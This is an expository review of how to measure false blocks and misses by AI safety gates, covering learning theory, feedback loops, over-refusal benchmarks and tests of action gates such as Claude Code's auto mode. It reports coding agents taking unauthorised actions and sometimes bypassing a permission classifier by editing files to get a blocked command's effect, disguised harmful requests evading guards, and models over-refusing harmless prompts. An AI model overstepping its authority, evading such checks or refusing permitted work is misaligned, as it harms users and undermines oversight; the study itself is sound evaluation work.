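Computer scientists have studied how well a classifier can perform when it learns as it goes and gets feedback only on what it allows. *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) introduced a model of this, in which the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to bite it. Throwing away a good apple corresponds to a false block, and biting a rotten one to a miss.

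Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the main result of that work. Take a learner that would make at most M_miss misses and M_false false blocks if it received feedback on every decision. There is a way to convert it into a learner that receives feedback only on allowed items and makes, on average over T decisions, at most

M_miss + 2√(T × M_false)

mistakes. To see where the square root comes from, suppose the converted learner allows each item that the original would block with a small probability p. It then lets through at most pT harmful items for the sake of information. Each time the original learner would have discovered a false block, the converted one makes about 1/p of them before it happens to allow such an item and finds out, so these add up to at most M_false/p. The sum of pT and M_false/p is smallest when p = √(M_false/T), which gives the square-root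 term.

For a million decisions, with M_miss and M_false both equal to 10, full feedback limits the learner to 20 mistakes. With one-sided feedback the limit is about 6,300. Roughly half of these are harmful items the learner allows in order to learn, and the rest are undiscovered false blocks. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, the same calculation gives a much smaller p, one in 10,000, so the learner experiments less and learns more slowly. The limits become 100 deliberately allowed harmful items and 100,000 undiscovered false blocks. All these limits are worst cases, in which an adversary chooses the hardest possible sequence of items.

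How much the missing feedback matters also depends on what the gate has to learn. Suppose only one of very many destinations for code is acceptable, and the gate has to find it. With full feedback, it needs to make only one mistake. Raman and colleagues' result implies that with feedback only on allowed pushes, the number of mistakes grows with the square root of T, because the gate has to keep trying destinations that are probably bad. If instead all destinations but one are acceptable, the gate can allow everything until its first miss and make no mistakes after that. A gate that allows by default therefore learns its exceptions quickly, but it learns each one by allowing a bad push, which may be intolerable when the harm is severe.

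Raman and colleagues prove that if some rule available to the learner is always right, the worst-case number of mistakes over T decisions stays bounded, grows like √T, or grows in proportion to T. The √T case does not arise with full feedback.

A more recent paper, *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, examines learners that make no random choices. If the best available rule makes k mistakes over T decisions, then in the hard but learnable cases a randomised learner makes about k + √T mistakes and a deterministic one about √(kT). With k = 100 and a million decisions, that is 1,100 mistakes for the randomised learner and 10,000 for the deterministic one, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An operator could therefore avoid random releases, but would still have to release some items, because the deterministic learner also gets feedback only on what it allows.

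*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner that sees all n items at once and can decide them in any order. A gate on live traffic can't choose the order, but an operator releasing requests from a backlog of blocked ones can. Choosing the order makes some problems easier, so that mistakes grow no faster than the logarithm of n. It helps little when any one of a large group of items might be the only acceptable one, because the learner learns little about the others from finding that one is harmful. Mistakes then still grow roughly with √n.

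### Retraining on data that the gate has shaped

A gate also changes the traffic that reaches it. Users learn which words to avoid, agents try another route after a block, and attackers move to whatever gets through. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) develops a general theory of models that influence the data they are later trained on. In one of its examples, a bank charges a borrower a high interest rate because it expects a default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

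Let θ stand for a gate's internal settings, D(θ) for the labelled items that arise while that gate is running, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on an item z. Repeated retraining means choosing the settings that would have worked best on the latest data:

θ_next = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over items z from D(θ_current).

A gate is stable if retraining returns the same gate. It is optimal if no other gate would have a lower average loss, with each gate measured on the data it would itself produce. A stable gate need not be optimal, because retraining compares gates only on the data the current one has produced.

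Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model under three conditions. The loss must curve upwards everywhere by at least γ (strong convexity). Its slope must change by at most β for each unit of change in the model's settings or the data (joint smoothness). Each unit of change in the settings must also shift the data by at most ε, where ε is smaller than γ/β. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that convergence is not guaranteed if any condition fails.

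In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, the data flip from one extreme to the other whenever the model crosses a midpoint, so retraining alternates forever. The same could happen to a gate if attackers give up whenever it is strict. The next round of training data would then contain little harm, the retrained gate would be lax, and the attackers would come back.

Even if retraining settles, the resulting model may be poor. Perdomo and colleagues show that, if the loss also changes only gradually with the data, the distance between any stable model and any optimal one has an upper bound that shrinks as ε does. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model has the highest possible loss. This happens when ε exceeds γ/(2β), including some values at which retraining reliably converges. An operator who saw the gate stop changing could mistake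 that for success.

The original theorem requires a loss that is strongly convex in the gate's settings, so it does not cover neural networks, which modern gates usually are. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the theory so that the data depend on the model's predictions rather than its settings. This suits gates better because users respond to what a gate blocks.

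Retraining a gate only on reviewed blocks departs from the theory in a more important way. The reviewed blocks can be treated as D(θ), but the operator's goal is not a low loss on those blocks. If a kind of request is harmful 25% of the time and the threshold is 10%, the gate should block it. But if users appeal as in the example above, only about 8% of the reviewed requests of that kind are harmful. A gate retrained on them would score such requests below the threshold and allow them all. In the next round there would be no blocks of that kind to appeal, so the reviewed data would contain nothing to correct the mistake.

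The opposite loop arises if the operator treats every block as correct unless an appeal succeeds. In the same example, 60 appeals succeed and the operator labels the other 340 blocked items as harmful, although 240 of them were acceptable. Retraining on those labels makes the gate repeat most of its false blocks with more confidence.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, prove how far such a loop can go. In their model, a police officer visits one of two neighbourhoods each day. The choice is random, in proportion to the crimes on record for each, and any crime the officer discovers goes on the record. They represent the record as an urn of coloured balls. If there are n_A balls for neighbourhood A and n_B for B, and visits turn up crime with probabilities λ_A and λ_B, then the chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

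n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

The neighbourhood with more balls gets more visits and so gains more balls. If visits turn up crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B, the share of visits that go to B approaches 100%. If the two rates are equal, the long-run split is random and depends on the starting record, so the system never learns that the neighbourhoods are alike. Counting crimes that residents report reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

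The correction is to discard records from each neighbourhood in proportion to how often the officer visits it. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, the system drops 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. New records then accumulate in proportion to the true rates. Ensign and colleagues point out that this is a version of inverse-probability weighting. They simulated it with data from Oakland's two busiest neighbourhoods, where the busier one should have received 56.7% of the visits. The uncorrected urn sent every visit there, while the corrected one settled near 56.7%.

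An operator could create the same loop by assigning reviewers to each kind of blocked action in proportion to the violations already confirmed there. If 11% of blocked software installations and 10% of blocked database changes were real violations, the reviewers would eventually examine only installations and stop finding false blocks of database changes.

The analogy is loose. Ensign and colleagues' system keeps only a count of crimes. An operator who also records the reviews that found no violation can calculate a rate for each kind of action, which prevents the runaway effect as long as every kind continues to get some reviews. The crime rates in the model are fixed, whereas attackers respond to a gate. Officers discover crime by visiting an area, but an operator learns nothing from a block until somebody reviews it. The correction also assumes that discovered and reported crimes reflect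 the true rates, which is clearly not the case for appeals, the nearest equivalent to residents' reports.

### Getting the missing labels

Random audits are the most dependable remedy, and their main drawback is the time they take reviewers. An automated judge can reduce that time. Suppose a language model labels all 400 blocks in the example and calls 280 of them acceptable. Human reviewers check 40 at random and disagree with the model on four, finding three acceptable blocks that it had called harmful and one harmful block that it had called acceptable. The net correction is two in 40, or 20 in 400, which raises the estimate to 300 acceptable blocks. The standard error falls from about 27 to about 20, because the sample now only has to measure the model's errors. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) combines it with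 the theory of repeated retraining.

An operator can find out which actions to review by running a new gate silently beside the old one, logging its verdicts without enforcing them. Suppose the new gate would allow 250 of the 400 actions that the old gate blocked, and block 50 that the old gate allowed. The difference between the two gates' error counts depends only on those 300 actions, so reviewers can ignore the other 99,700 when comparing the gates. The 50 actions took place, so their consequences may help the reviewers, but the 250 never happened, so silent running cannot show whether the new gate is right to allow them. Silent running also tests the new gate on traffic that the old one has shaped, including whatever agents tried after a block.

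The only way to see what blocked actions would have done is to release some of them. For mild and reversible harms, this may be the best source of labels. An operator might let through one in twenty blocked edits to scratch files and see what breaks. But if the operator released 5% of all 400 blocked actions at random, about 15 of the 20 released would be acceptable and 5 harmful. If a false block counts as one unit of harm and a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the operator would cause 5,000 units of harm to avoid 15 and gain 20 labels. An attacker could also resubmit a blocked request until it was released by chance. For severe harms, there is also an ethical objection, because the victims of a deliberate release would be outsiders who never agreed to the experiment.

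Releasing only low-risk blocks keeps the harm small, but the results cannot safely be extended to high-risk blocks. Those still have no chance of release, so weighting the released cases cannot account for them. The operator also needs a way to identify low-risk blocks without relying on the scores it is trying to check.

For dangerous items, the remaining option is for someone to review the blocked item and decide whether it was acceptable. Review can replace release only if reviewers can recognise harm without seeing the outcome. They often can when harm is defined by a written policy, because whether a refund needed approval does not depend on what happened next. Judging actual harm is much harder. The harm from a deletion depends on what was in the folder, and whether a biology answer would have helped a poisoner depends on who asked and what they already knew.

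Random sampling removes the bias in which items get reviewed, but it doesn't correct errors in the reviews themselves. Suppose reviewers wrongly call 10% of the acceptable blocks harmful and 20% of the harmful ones acceptable. If they reviewed all 400 blocks, they would count 290 as acceptable, close to the true 300, because the two kinds of error mostly cancel out in the total. But 50 of the individual labels would be wrong, and a gate retrained on the labels would learn from those mistakes. Experiments are needed to measure how often real reviewers make such errors.

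*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* suggests using experts' decisions as labels for cases with no observed outcome when the experts consistently decide such cases the same way. This goes wrong if they agree because they share a mistake. For example, specialists who all regard a laboratory technique as dangerous would consistently approve blocks of harmless questions about it. If the gate never let such questions through, no outcome would ever contradict them.

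## Benchmark tests: labelled examples of acceptable things that look dangerous

Researchers can make up for missing labels by writing the test items themselves. They know which requests are harmless because they wrote them, so when a gate blocks a harmless one, they can count it as a false block without waiting for an appeal or releasing anything dangerous. A benchmark is a fixed set of such items with a method for scoring systems on them.

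### How to build a false-block benchmark

The harmless items have to be difficult. Almost any gate will allow a request for a soup recipe, so a test made of such requests would give every gate a false-block rate near zero. Designers therefore look for harmless items that resemble harmful ones. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) quote a typical example in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*: "How can I not bomb the test at school?" A gate that reacts to the word "bomb" will block this question unless it also takes the rest of the sentence into account.

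A benchmark also needs harmful items, since a gate that allows everything makes no false blocks. Ideally, each harmless item has a harmful partner that differs only in what makes it harmful. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) applies this idea to test whether agents inside a company respect the limits of their authority. It sets each task in two simulated worlds that call for different answers, and in 140 of the 142 tasks, the agent's starting text is identical in both. In those tasks, a gate that reads only this text and always treats identical text the same way must be right in one world and wrong in the other. It would judge about half the items correctly, which could be mistaken for partial skill, but it could get both members of a pair right in at most 2 of the 142 tasks (1.4%).

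Designers can also mislabel their own items. A question that seems harmless to its author might ask for something a chemist would recognise as dangerous. To catch such errors, some teams have people review the items, some have several language models vote, and those who test agents can run each command and look at the result. *Ajar* (2026), a benchmark of how much unneeded access an agent's defences leave open, records whether each label was confirmed by an existing benchmark's own checks or only asserted by Ajar's designers. Because the existing checks test whether the agent reached its goal, they can support an "allow" label but not a "deny" label.

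Röttger and colleagues set the pattern in 2023 with XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts of ten kinds and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. They wrote the prompts by hand, which limited how many they could include. A year later, Cui and colleagues automated the work in OR-Bench. They had a language model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that still sounded harmful, and had other models vote on whether the results were harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 that leading models were especially likely to refuse. In their tests, models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Most of the safer models had apparently become safer by refusing more prompts of both kinds, rather than by getting better at telling them apart.

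In 2025 Zhehao Zhang and colleagues published FalseReject, which has 16,000 prompts in 44 sensitive categories and a test set labelled by people. They tested 29 models and found that over-refusal persisted. All three projects mainly measured over-refusal by the main model. Newer benchmarks test the gates directly, and several test agents' actions rather than users' requests.

### Guards that check text

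Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guard models, which are gates that developers can download and place around a main model. The benchmark has 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 43% of them safe. Four reasoning models answered them, two of which had been altered to suppress refusals, so that the collection would include plenty of harmful answers. The guards then judged the prompts, the models' written reasoning and the final replies. Some guards leaned heavily towards one kind of error. Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's Llama Guard 2 had far higher false-block rates than miss rates, while Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard had the opposite fault. The most balanced results were these:

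| Judged | Guard | False-block rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | PolyGuard-8B | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| Reasoning | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 15.8% | 13.7% |
| Final reply | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 14.8% | 10.6% |

Reasoning was the hardest text for most of the guards to classify. Their developers had trained most of them on prompts and finished replies, and reasoning can differ sharply from the reply that follows. For example, when a user asked how to get mace past airport security, one model's reasoning described ways to hide the mace, but its reply was a refusal. Adding a gate on reasoning may catch more harm, but operators should expect more false blocks from it than from a gate on prompts.

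The error rate on prompts is high for a fairly easy test. Wu and colleagues took the safe prompts from logged conversations with ChatGPT, rather than from a collection of safe prompts that look dangerous, and the harmful ones from a separate dataset of attacks. A guard could therefore partly tell the two apart by style. The errors had recognisable causes. For example, one guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, flagged a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice.

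Lookalikes are not always harder to classify, at least for a guard trained with them in mind. Islam and colleagues built LR-Guard, which compares a benign reading of each prompt with a harmful one before deciding whether to block it. On XSTest, it blocked 4.0% of the safe prompts (10 of 250) and missed 4.5% of the unsafe ones (9 of 200). Islam and colleagues present the false-block rate as an improvement on the slower guard that LR-Guard learned from, which blocked 4.8%. But LR-Guard made only two fewer false blocks, and it missed three more unsafe prompts. Differences this small could be chance. If they are real, they look more like the result of a slightly laxer threshold than of a guard that is better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones.

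### Separating the gate's blocks from the model's refusals

Tests of a combined system often do not distinguish the gate's blocks from the main model's own refusals. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two are easy to separate. The gate in that paper answers every blocked request with the same refusal message. Testers know this message, so they can count the blocks by counting exact matches. Any other refusal comes from the main model, which never receives blocked requests.

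They applied this to WildGuard in front of two models that accept both text and images. Each test used 100 harmful requests disguised as programming or logic exercises. When WildGuard read the disguised text, it blocked 28 to 30 requests and the model refused another 34 to 44, so WildGuard produced 41–45% of the refusals. When the harmful text was inside an image, which WildGuard cannot read, it produced none of the refusals. Some evaluations instead show the gate the undisguised request, which no real gate would have. Under that setup, WildGuard blocked 98 of the 100 requests and produced 99% of the refusals. Reporting only the whole system's refusals would not reveal these differences.

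Counting blocks this way shows what stopped a request, but not what would have happened without the gate. Finding that out requires running the same requests through the model alone. In one of the tests, WildGuard blocked 28 of 100 attacks, but the share of attacks that succeeded fell only from 57% without the gate to 48% with it, so most of the blocked attacks would apparently have failed anyway.

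The same comparison works for false blocks. Suppose a gate blocks 20 of 100 acceptable requests, and the main model, tested alone, refuses 8 of those 20 and 5 of the other 80. The whole system turns away 25 requests. Removing the gate would still leave 13 refusals, so at most 12 people would get an answer that they do not get now. An operator who credited the gate with all 25 would expect far too much from retraining it, and even the gate's own count of 20 is too high for this purpose. (These counts are invented.)

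Zhang and colleagues also found that two text-only guards had a false-block rate of zero on 200 harmless requests shown as images. That rate was meaningless because the images never reached the guards, which also blocked none of 100 harmful requests. A third guard, which can read images, blocked 99 of the 100 harmful ones. A false-block rate should therefore be reported with a miss rate measured on the same kind of input.

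### An action gate given ambiguous instructions

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran the first independent test of Claude Code's auto mode. They wrote 128 prompts asking the agent to cancel jobs, restart services, clean up files or delete branches. The prompts made clear what the user wanted done but left open exactly which items the user meant, how far the effects might spread or how risky the action was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and Ji and colleagues compared each with a prepared list of what the user had authorised.

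| | Gate blocked | Gate allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised actions | 22 | 89 | 111 |
| Unauthorised actions | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| Total | 49 | 204 | 253 |

The false-block rate is 22/111, or 19.8%, and the miss rate is 115/142, or 81.0%.

These rates describe auto mode as a whole, including 93 edits to files inside the project, which its classifier never checks. Agents sometimes bypassed the classifier by editing a file to get the same effect as an unavailable command. All 49 blocks were among the 160 actions the classifier checked. For these actions, Ji and colleagues report a false-block rate of 31.9% and a miss rate of 70.3%, which implies that 69 were authorised and 91 were not.

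The classifier therefore blocked 32% of the authorised actions (22 of 69) and 30% of the unauthorised ones (27 of 91), which is about as good as blocking three in ten actions at random.

This is partly because some of the labels depended on facts that were not available to the classifier. The researchers had set up the environment, so they knew which jobs belonged to the user, but the prompt often left this out. The agent could look for clues, but the classifier does not receive the output of the agent's commands, so even a correct choice could look like a guess. A test with many such cases will raise at least one of the error rates, whatever the classifier decides.

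Ambiguity also made the agent exceed its authority more often. Of the 253 actions, 56% were unauthorised, far more than in normal use. This inflates the gate's precision, which was 55% (27 of 49 blocks), but does not in itself change the false-block or miss rate. Anthropic reports much lower error rates for auto mode. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload and do not treat their results as contradicting Anthropic's. Their sample was fairly small. If the 111 authorised actions were independent, the 95% interval for the false-block rate would be about 13% to 28%. The true uncertainty is greater because several actions often came from the same prompt.

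Researchers can measure how much ambiguity matters by varying it while keeping everything else the same. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) does this for agents without a gate. Across 69 families of tasks, it rewrites each instruction at several levels of clarity, for instance about what to do and which target to act on, while the environment, tools and scoring stay fixed. Any change in the agent's behaviour must then come from the wording. A similar experiment on a gate would show how quickly false blocks fall as instructions become clearer.

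*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) comes close to this. It reuses the 128 prompts with Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and concludes that permission checks improve when the gate is given an explicit statement of what the user has authorised. The study also shows that products are hard to compare, because each product's gate checks actions proposed by that product's own agent. A gate may therefore make fewer false blocks only because its agent proposes fewer borderline actions. To compare checking methods fairly, the study had to apply them to the same recorded actions.

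### Safe twins

The result of a shell command often depends on code that the command does not show. If an agent runs "make clean" to clear out old build files, the computer follows instructions in a file called a Makefile. These may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this problem in *Shall We Approve?*.

Wu and colleagues started with 13 small projects in which a user makes a harmless request, such as deploying a website, and names a tool to use. In the dangerous version, the tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the request never mentioned. The harmful code sits in a readable script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program that the gate cannot read. After discarding unsuitable combinations, they had 102 dangerous tasks. They gave each one a "safe twin" with the same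 request, command and files, except that the tool does only its job, so any block of the twin's command is a false block.

Their checks on the labels were unusually thorough. They ran all 204 tools and confirmed that every dangerous one did damage and that every twin did its job without causing any. They then gave two language models the complete code and the resulting file changes. None of the models' 1,224 judgements contradicted a label.

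The existing gates in the test were three guard models, Claude Code's auto mode and CARE, which checks commands against fixed rules and refers unclear cases to a language model. The researchers' own gate, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project before deciding whether to allow it. It records which files changed, which connections the command attempted and whether it read any passwords or keys. A language model then compares this record with the user's request. If Caper blocks the command, it restores the project to its earlier state and tells the agent why.

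| System | Twins blocked (false-block rate) | Harmful commands blocked | Dangerous tasks ending in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 2.0% | 2.0% | 69.6% |
| TS-Guard | 8.8% | 8.8% | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 15.7% | 14.7% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.6% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 3.9% | 3.9% | 62.7% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 2.0% | 62.7% | 6.9% |
| Caper | 1.0% | 84.3% | 7.8% |

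Without a gate, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The last two columns need not add up to 100%, because an agent sometimes avoids the dangerous tool on its own. The researchers also tested YoloFS, which shows the agent what its command has changed and lets it undo the damage. YoloFS never blocks anything, so it has no false-block rate. With YoloFS, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

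Every existing gate blocked the twins about as often as the dangerous commands. Qwen3Guard had a false-block rate of zero because it blocked no commands at all, like the text-only guards tested on images. The low rates for CARE and auto mode mostly reflect how innocent the commands looked. Auto mode's 3.9% was measured after Wu and colleagues replaced its usual classifier model with one from OpenAI, so it is not the rate of the product that Anthropic sells.

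With only 102 twins, a single false block moves the false-block rate by about one percentage point. The 95% interval for this rate is 0.2–5.3% for Caper, 1.5–9.7% for auto mode and 9.9–24.0% for gpt-oss-safeguard. The test gives good evidence that Caper makes fewer false blocks than gpt-oss-safeguard, but not that it makes fewer than auto mode. Caper's advantage over auto mode in catching harmful commands is far too large to be due to chance.

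### Seeing the effects or predicting them

Caper might have done well just because its language model was good at the job. To test this, Wu and colleagues gave the same model different evidence:

| What the model saw | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

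To make the predictions, a model read the command and the files it referred to, then described what the command would probably do. This cut harm at least as much as running the command did, but the gate still blocked 63 of the 102 twins. Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction leaves the gate uncertain. Predictions reduced false blocks of readable scripts from 17 to 12 of 26, but raised those of compiled twins from 20 to all 24. The predicting model could not read the compiled programs, and the gate apparently treated an unknown effect as a reason to block. Observing the effects removed that uncertainty, and the gate then blocked only one twin, a compiled one.

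Giving the model more of the conversation did not have the same benefit. When it saw only the command, 44.1% of dangerous tasks ended in harm and it blocked 52.0% of twins. With the full dialogue, harm fell to 17.6% but false blocks rose to 61.8%. The extra context made the model block more readily without helping it distinguish dangerous tasks from their twins.

Whether observed effects reduce both errors depends on the model that reads the report. With a weaker model, they reduced false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. That model evidently used the report to clear harmless commands but failed to act on it when the command was harmful.

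The test's design also favoured Caper, because the twins differ only in what the tool does, which is what Caper observes. Many false blocks have other causes. For example, running a push to a company repository in isolation would not reveal whether the company trusts that repository. A gate also cannot safely run a command whose main effect is outside the isolated copy, such as sending an email or changing a remote server.

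A broader test, SABER, suggests that Caper has drawbacks that the twins do not show. It contains 682 tasks in which a reasonable-looking request can lead to harm. Compared with no gate, Caper reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 19.7% to 6.7%, but the share that the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%. Caper blocked at least one command in 79% of the tasks. SABER has no safe twins, so the number of false blocks is unknown, but the fall in safe completions suggests that some blocks stopped legitimate work.

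### What counts as a false block, and who decides

The twin test counts a false block only if the gate stops the command that runs the tool. By this definition, TS-Guard falsely blocked 9 of 102 twins (8.8%). But it blocked at least one command in 177 of all 204 tasks (86.8%). Even if these included all 102 dangerous tasks, they also included at least 75 twins. A few of the extra blocks may have been justified, since an agent can do something risky during a harmless task. Still, the 8.8% figure greatly understates how often a developer would be interrupted during harmless tasks.

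Automatic scoring can make the same mistakes as the gates. Wu and colleagues checked SABER's scoring program and found that it had recorded harm when an agent searched text for the name of a file-copying program, and when an agent wrote a script without running it. Their corrections reduced the recorded harm for every system, for example from 22.9% to 19.7% with no gate. Wu and colleagues also developed Caper, one of the gates being compared, which is a little awkward, but Caper had the lowest rate of harm under both the original and the corrected scoring.

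Other disputes are about how strict a safeguard should be. Islam and colleagues trained one version of LR-Guard on a dataset called WildGuardMix. It blocked 6.1% of the acceptable prompts in that dataset's test set and 40.1% of those in another dataset, AEGIS2.0. When they trained the same design on AEGIS2.0, its false-block rate there fell to 16.5%, but its miss rate rose from 6.0% to 9.7%. Unfamiliar topics or wording may have caused some of the first version's false blocks on AEGIS2.0. But its low miss rate suggests that it was stricter than the people who labelled AEGIS2.0, and no test can determine which standard an operator should adopt.

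Disagreement among annotators adds to the problem, and replacing them with language models may not solve it. In *TRACE*, three models voted on each label, including one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and guards built on Qwen models generally scored best. *TRACE* attributes this to the strength of the underlying models. Another possible explanation is that related models tend to agree about what is harmful, in which case the scores partly measure how similar a guard is to the Qwen model that voted.

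Developers may also tune a gate to a test, deliberately or not. XSTest has been public since 2023, so anyone training a guard today can include many sentences like the one about bombing a test. LR-Guard's 4% is good evidence that it handles this known kind of error, but weaker evidence about errors nobody has written down yet. A gate could allow every pun in XSTest and still block "hello!". The harmful prompts in TRACE come from a dataset used to train Octopus, one of the guards tested. Octopus still did not come first, but its score is hard to compare with those of guards that were not trained on such material.

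Researchers can replace safe twins more easily than hand-written sentences, by generating new projects and hiding the harmful code in new places. They could also keep some of the twins secret. Neither step would make the twins representative of developers' actual work.

### Why a benchmark rate is not a rate of wrongly blocked users

Zhang and colleagues ran three guards on two sets of harmless prompts from OR-Bench, an ordinary set and an especially difficult one. Each number below is out of 100.

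| Guard | Harmful prompts blocked | Difficult harmless prompts blocked | Ordinary harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 10 | 1 |

On both sets, Llama Guard 3 makes far fewer false blocks than the other two, which are about equal, but it misses more harm. The false-block rates are five to ten times higher on the difficult set. Cui and colleagues chose those prompts because other models had refused them, so a high rate was almost guaranteed. Zhang and colleagues warn that it is never the rate to expect in use. The ordinary prompts were also written for a benchmark about refusals, and real users may send a very different mixture.

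Calculating an overall false-block rate also requires knowing how common each kind of item is. Suppose an action gate blocks 19.8% of acceptable actions when the instructions are ambiguous, as auto mode did in the test by Ji and colleagues, and 0.2% of other acceptable actions (an invented figure). If 1% of acceptable actions follow ambiguous instructions, the overall false-block rate is about 0.4%. If 10% do, it is about 2.2%. The benchmark doesn't measure that share, which has to be counted in the gate's real traffic.

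## Measurements on live traffic

Live traffic has the real mixture of requests that benchmarks lack, but it has no labels. All the published rates therefore rely on a substitute for labels, and each substitute has its own bias.

### Substitutes for labels

The simplest substitute is to assume that all the traffic is acceptable, so that every block is a false one. With b for the base rate, f for the false-block rate and m for the miss rate, as before, the share of items that a gate blocks is really

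(1 − b)f + b(1 − m).

This is larger than f for any gate that blocks harmful items more often than acceptable ones, so the assumption makes a useful gate look worse than it is. The fewer false blocks the gate makes, the larger the relative error. For example, suppose that a gate blocks 0.4% of all items and misses 17% of the harmful ones. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, the actual false-block rate is about 0.32%. If 0.48% of items are harmful, correct blocks account for the whole 0.4% and the gate makes no false blocks. For a gate that blocks 8.5% of items, accounting for the same share of harmful items would change the estimate by less than half a percentage point.

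An operator can instead have a person or a stronger model regrade a sample of decisions with more time or context. The estimate then depends on the grader's accuracy. A grader model closely related to the gate may make the same mistakes and mark false blocks as correct, which makes the estimated false positive rate too low.

Anthropic used re-grading to compare auto mode with manual approval. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model score how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is evidence about misses, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions are not typical of all sessions. Measuring the false-block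 rate would require similar grading of the actions that auto mode blocked, which Anthropic does not report.

The choice of sample matters as much as the choice of grader. Cursor, a code editor with its own AI agents, has a gate that is also called Auto-review. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a test set for this gate, built from about 12 hours of the company's own developer sessions. Removing repeats of common actions left 6,122 labelled rows and covered more kinds of action for the same labelling effort. But the most common actions are mostly routine ones that any gate would allow, so a false-block rate on the reduced set would probably be higher than the one developers experience. An operator could correct for this by recording how often each action occurred and weighting it accordingly.

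The easiest labels to collect are users' own decisions, where any action a user approved counts as acceptable. OpenAI evaluates its gate this way, but the method is biased because some users approve actions they shouldn't.

### Ten thousand actions and fifty-two oversteps

Anthropic has published more detail about auto mode than other companies have about their action gates. The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026, applies a written policy. Users can edit three parts of the policy: the trusted repositories and services, the block rules, and the exceptions. The classifier checks each action against the block rules, then against the exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised it.

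Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge an action by its real effect. A chain of commands counts as one action, and if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents. The classifier also interprets authorisation narrowly. For example, it treats "Can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission for the agent to change anything.

Because the slower second pass rechecks only what the fast first pass flagged, it can cancel blocks but cannot add any. False blocks can therefore only fall, and misses can only rise. Anthropic measured both effects on three sets of actions. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals calculated from the sample sizes:

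| Test set | Error | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' sessions | False blocks | 8.5% (8.0–9.1%) | 0.4% (0.3–0.5%) |
| 52 real oversteps | Misses | 6.6% (2–17%) | 17% (9–30%) |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% (1.1–2.8%) | 5.7% (4.4–7.3%) |

The interval for real oversteps is wide because there are only 52 cases, so each one changes the miss rate by almost two percentage points. A 17% miss rate means about nine misses, and three more or fewer would have made it 23% or 12%. Anthropic would need about 220 cases to narrow the interval to five points either side. It can collect thousands of acceptable actions, but it can add an overstep only when an agent attempts something dangerous in a real session and a person notices and records it.

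The second pass can only raise the miss rate, so it certainly let more real oversteps through, even though the two intervals for them overlap. It added five or six misses, and the interval for the increase runs from about 5 to 22 percentage points.

These intervals account only for random sampling error, and the samples have other problems. Anthropic tuned the first pass on the same 52 oversteps, so its 6.6% miss rate is probably too low. The 52 also come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any oversteps that nobody noticed.

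The 0.4% figure has a different weakness, because Anthropic seems to have assumed that the 10,000 actions were benign and doesn't describe labelling them one by one. If so, some of the roughly 40 blocks may have been correct, and 0.4% is an upper limit on the false-block rate in that sample.

Other users could still have a much higher rate, because the sample came from employees of the company that built the gate. Anthropic notes that auto mode at first treats little beyond the repository in use as trusted, so a new customer will have more false blocks than a team that has listed its other repositories and cloud storage as trusted. The rate also depends on how clear the instructions are. Ji and colleagues measured a 19.8% false-block rate on deliberately ambiguous prompts.

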